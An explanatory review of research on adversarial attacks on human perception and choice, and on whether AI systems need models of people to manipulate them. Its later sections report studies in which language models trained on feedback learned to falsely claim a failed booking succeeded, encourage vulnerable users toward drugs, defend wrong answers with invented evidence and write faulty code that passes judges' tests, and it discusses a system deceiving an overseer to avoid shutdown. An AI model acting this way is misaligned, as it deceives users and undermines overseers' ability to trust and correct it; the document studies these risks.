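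A brief glimpse leaves little time for later stages of vision to correct a first impression. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, though neither showed one. People chose the version altered to push neural networks towards the answer "cat" slightly but reliably more often than the 50% expected by chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

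A reliable bias can still be tiny. Suppose people chose the "cat" version 52% of the time. In 100 independent choices, chance alone would typically move the result by 5 percentage points and hide the effect. In 10,000 choices, chance would typically move it by only half a point, so 52% would be clear evidence of a bias, even though the alteration had changed only about one choice in 50. Transfer attacks on networks have much larger effects. The best one described earlier fooled a vision transformer on about nine pictures in ten, though with a budget of 16 steps.

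People and networks seem to share some sensitivity to the same patterns, perhaps because both learn from similar natural images, though this doesn't show that they process images the same way. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess how a machine would label images designed to fool it. People's guesses reliably matched the machine's labels for several kinds of image, including television-like static, handwritten digits, photographs and 3D objects. The paper concludes that human intuition is a useful guide to a network's mistakes.

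*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) disputes this. It reports that agreement was weak, varied a lot between people and images, and often came from educated guesses based on features such as colour. Someone who has to call a yellow blur either a lemon or a submarine will probably say lemon, even without seeing a lemon in it. Colour wouldn't help them choose between a lemon, a banana and a canary.

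The paper's five experiments varied the images, the available answers, the attack method and the data used to train the network. People's agreement with the machine's labels fell to near chance once these factors were controlled. People seldom agreed with the machine even when several networks confidently gave an image the same label. Agreement among surrogate networks usually helps an attack transfer to another network, but it poorly predicted what people would see.

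## Could a system exploit people without a model of them?

In the experiments with altered pictures, networks served as rough models of human vision, and the pictures had a small effect on people. Headlines, offers and arguments can influence people much more. *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by Kumar and Garrabrant, argues that developers should look for ways to build advanced AI systems that don't model humans, partly because such systems would be worse at manipulating people.

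### The argument for leaving out human models

Kumar and Garrabrant use "human model" to mean anything a system learns about what people value, approve of or do, such as a network that predicts whether someone would say yes or no to a proposal. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". A system with a good psychological model could work out which mistakes its overseers tend to make and which loopholes they would miss.

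Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about audits. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network and people check the result. To use made-up numbers, say one design in ten is good and every good design passes the check. If the system knows nothing about people, perhaps 5% of its bad designs also pass by chance, so 69% of the designs that pass are good. If the system has learned what people approve of and can make half of its bad designs pass, that figure falls to 18%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who studies past tests instead of the material.

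Kumar and Garrabrant concede that removing the human model leaves part of the problem. When developers reject a flawed design, change the system and try again, they favour systems whose flaws they fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant call this "outer-loop optimisation" and consider it less worrying than optimisation inside the system, because it is weaker and happens less often.

A system's model of people corresponds to an attacker's surrogate network, and a person's approval corresponds to the answer to a query. With such a model, the system can test thousands of designs before anyone sees one. Without it, the system learns only when a person responds. But Square Attack, which doesn't model its target, fooled undefended image networks within a few dozen queries. If feedback works as well on people, a system that receives their reactions could still be dangerous without a model of them.

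### Headlines chosen by clicks

The media company Upworthy ran a search of this kind on its readers. For each article, its editors made several combinations of headline and image, and the website showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. The editors usually published the winner, but they could write new versions and test again if they didn't like the results.

*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains 32,487 of these experiments, run from 2013 to 2015. By the end of 2013, people were sharing Upworthy's articles on Facebook more often than those of all mainstream US media combined.

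A system can count clicks without a model of the reader, but it needs many readers to compare headlines this way. The archive contains about 538 million showings and 8.2 million clicks, or roughly 3,600 showings and 54 clicks for each version. At that scale, chance typically moves the difference between two versions by about 0.3 percentage points, a fifth of the average click rate. A test with thousands of readers could therefore detect only fairly large differences between two headlines.

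The editors also used their own knowledge of people, since they tested only the versions they expected to be most influential. Their judgement worked like the squares and stripes in Square Attack, which make each random change more likely to help. The archive therefore shows what feedback adds to human intuition, but it can't show how well a system with no knowledge of people would do. A click also doesn't prove that the reader was exploited, because they may have enjoyed the article.

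Researchers later used the archive to learn what kinds of wording attract clicks. According to Matias (2024), one team found that negative words raised the click rate and positive words lowered it. Another found that pronouns such as "I" and "they" raised it, while "we" lowered it. Matias and his collaborators later discovered that readers in about 22% of the experiments had probably not been assigned at random. The findings still held after the archive was corrected. A writer can now apply them without running any tests, using the feedback from Upworthy's readers as prior knowledge.

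### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a surrogate model. They recorded people doing a simple task and trained a small recurrent network, with at most ten units, to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to steer this network's choices, and tested the adversary on new people.

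They considered training the adversary directly on people but judged it unfeasible, because people respond slowly and training needs many responses. In the two-choice task below, they compared adversaries trained for up to 900,000 iterations. If each iteration took one human choice, that much training would require 9,000 people making 100 choices each.

| Task | What the adversary controlled | Result with people |
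|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | When each square gave a reward | People chose the target square 70% of the time, against 50% for no preference |
| Pressing a key for "go" signals but not for rare "no-go" signals | The order of the signals | 11.7 errors per person, against 9.5 in random order |
| Investing money with a partner | How much the partner paid back | The adversary earned more than a partner that repaid at random |

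In the two-choice task, the adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square. It rewarded the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. To do this, it fed each person's choices into the network that Dezfouli and colleagues had fitted to earlier players.

In the signal task, the adversary had a model of people in general but received no information about the individual. It put more of the no-go signals towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but still spread them out, because a dense cluster would have kept people alert. This arrangement had a modest effect.

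The investment game lasted ten rounds. In each round, the person received 20 units and chose how much to hand over, the experimenter tripled that amount, and the adversary chose how much to return. The adversary returned generous amounts at first, which encouraged people to invest more, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a version to equalise the two players' earnings, and it narrowed the gap.

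A model of the wrong kind of learner was much less useful. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each option from its rewards. This adversary made Q-learners choose the target 73% of the time, but the network fitted to people chose it only 58% of the time. The adversary trained for people got that network to choose the target 76% of the time, and Q-learners 55%. A learner with no preference would choose the target 50% of the time. Relative to that baseline, the adversary trained on Q-learners lost about 65% of its effect when switched to the other kind of learner, and the one trained for people lost about 80%. Image attacks weaken in a similar way when the surrogate is a poor match for the target.

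### A rule about patterns does as well

The two-choice task came from a competition. *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, by Dan and Loewenstein, had invited researchers to steer people's choices with either quantitative models or general psychological principles. Some entries fixed all the rewards in advance, and others reacted to each person's choices.

Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, entered a simple reactive rule based on the idea that people like regularity. The rule rewarded every second choice of the target option, then every third, and later every fourth and fifth. If the person tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they returned to the target. The rule placed the other option's rewards where someone who kept choosing the target wouldn't find them, and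 left any remaining rewards for the end.

People chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as with Dezfouli and colleagues' trained adversary, although the two studies used different participants. The rule beat the next-best entry, a fixed schedule, by about five percentage points. It also cost people money, since those it had steered the least won about 28 rewards on average and the rest won 24.6.

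The competition's organisers reached a different conclusion in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), which reports that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape behaviour in this task. The disagreement may come from the two kinds of entry, since an earlier write-up by the organisers covered only the fixed schedules.

That would make sense, because someone who fixes the rewards in advance gets no feedback. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ ways to place 25 rewards among 100 trials, so there are about $6 \times 10^{46}$ possible schedules for the two options together. Nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them on people, but a model of the chooser lets a designer compare large numbers of schedules on a computer. A reactive rule requires less prediction, because it can respond when a person strays.

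The rule had no fitted model of anyone, but it did contain knowledge of people, because Shani-Narkiss and colleagues already suspected that people are drawn to patterns. A system without that idea would have had to find it by trial and error.

### Personal information against reward training

In political persuasion, a model of people in general seems to help more than facts about the particular person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

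Some of the models received personal information, such as the person's starting opinion, their reasons for it, and their age, gender and party. For other conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

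| Change to the system | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 points |
| Reward model, with open models | 2.32 points |
| Reward model, with leading companies' models | 0.63 points |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.29 points |

The instruction to use facts and evidence contained nothing about the individual, but it raised the average shift from 8.3 points to 10.6, about five times the increase from personal information. The instruction also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with this instruction and 78% of the time with other instructions.

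The experiment compares a system that has general knowledge of how people respond with one that also has facts about the particular person. Even without those facts, the language model could adapt to the person's replies. The experiment doesn't compare a model of people with pure feedback, because the reward model is a model of people. The system uses the reward model like a surrogate, trying out a dozen replies on it before the person sees one.

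Those replies may make a system much more persuasive. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than a 200-word message the model had written in advance, and for GPT-4.5 the conversation shifted them 52% more. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and gave the models room for more arguments, so adapting to the person may explain only part of the gain.

Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that people would hold such long political discussions outside a paid survey.

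### Misleading behaviour learned from approval

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this method with users whose approval is a poor guide to the quality of an answer. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the assistant on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

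Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Admitting the failure usually earned a bad rating, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues filtered such lies out of the training data, the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

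In another setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and only 2% approved of being encouraged. The assistant learned to recognise these vulnerable users from hints about their character and encouraged only them. Suppose encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by one point and lowers anyone else's by one. Encouraging everybody would lower the average rating by 0.96 points, while encouraging only the vulnerable 2% would raise it by 0.02. The feedback therefore rewards the assistant for learning to tell users apart, which is a simple form of human model.

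Williams and colleagues point out that an assistant usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its answers. It can therefore exploit only weaknesses that raters have in common.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found such weaknesses in real people. They trained one language model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs, and asked people to judge each model's output from before and after training. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

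After training, the share of outputs that human judges approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the share that were correct barely rose. In one version of the question-answering test, judges accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. In the programming test, the share of wrong programs that judges accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

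The programming reward involved no human ratings. Wen and colleagues had noticed that judges usually tried a few simple test cases, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for that problem. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed the judges' own tests, and its code became harder to read. In principle, a system could learn this without representing a person, because it only has to satisfy the tests. But the researchers had studied the judges before choosing the reward, so the reward reflected some knowledge of people.

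Neither study can show what feedback does alone. Language models learn from human writing before anyone rates their answers, so they already contain knowledge of how people think, argue and make mistakes. The ratings may have taught them new ways to mislead people, or may only have rewarded them for using what they had already learned. A clean test would give the same feedback to a system that had never learned from human data. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest getting closer to such a system by training it in virtual worlds instead of on human text and video.

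Even then, some information about people would probably get in. Kumar and Garrabrant note that a transit system has to suit its passengers, and that even abstract puzzles contain traces of the people who designed them.

### How people differ from classifiers

A classifier answers thousands of queries, gives the same answer to the same picture unless its owner adds randomness, and usually keeps no memory of earlier attempts. People answer far fewer questions, may answer the same one differently the next day, and remember what was tried before. Square Attack can undo a failed change and continue as before, but someone who catches a lie will trust the liar less. Repeated attempts on a person can also expose the attacker, as they can when a service monitors its queries for near-identical pictures.

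Each step of an attack on a person therefore changes the target, so Dezfouli and colleagues' network had to keep track of each player's history. *Position* (2025) argues that tests of AI systems that help people make decisions have to take human factors into account. It describes an attack that uses timing to exploit the order in which people act.

These differences favour an attacker with a model. Suppose a system has one chance to deceive a particular overseer, who will shut it down if the attempt fails. It can't learn from the failure, so, like a transfer attacker, it needs a good surrogate or prior. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument is strongest in this case, and removing the human model should make the system much less dangerous.

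The argument is weaker for a system that deals with many people. Each person can give one answer and see no repetition, as Upworthy's readers did. If a trick works on one person in a thousand, a system that tries it once on each of a million people will succeed about a thousand times, and it can reuse whatever worked. This search finds weaknesses that many people share. It can also find weaknesses particular to a small group if something in the conversation identifies the group's members.

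Ordinary records of human behaviour can also replace much of the practice on people. Dezfouli and colleagues built their surrogate for the two-choice task from the choices of 484 people whom no adversary was trying to steer, and the attack still worked on new players. A language model's training data contains far more information about people, though it is less orderly.

If people keep giving a system feedback, it may form a new model of them after developers remove the first. Hackenburg and colleagues used records of conversations to build a predictor of persuasion, just as attackers use a classifier's answers to train a surrogate. A system trained on enough approvals and rejections could learn to predict them too, even if its developers had kept all other human data out of its training.
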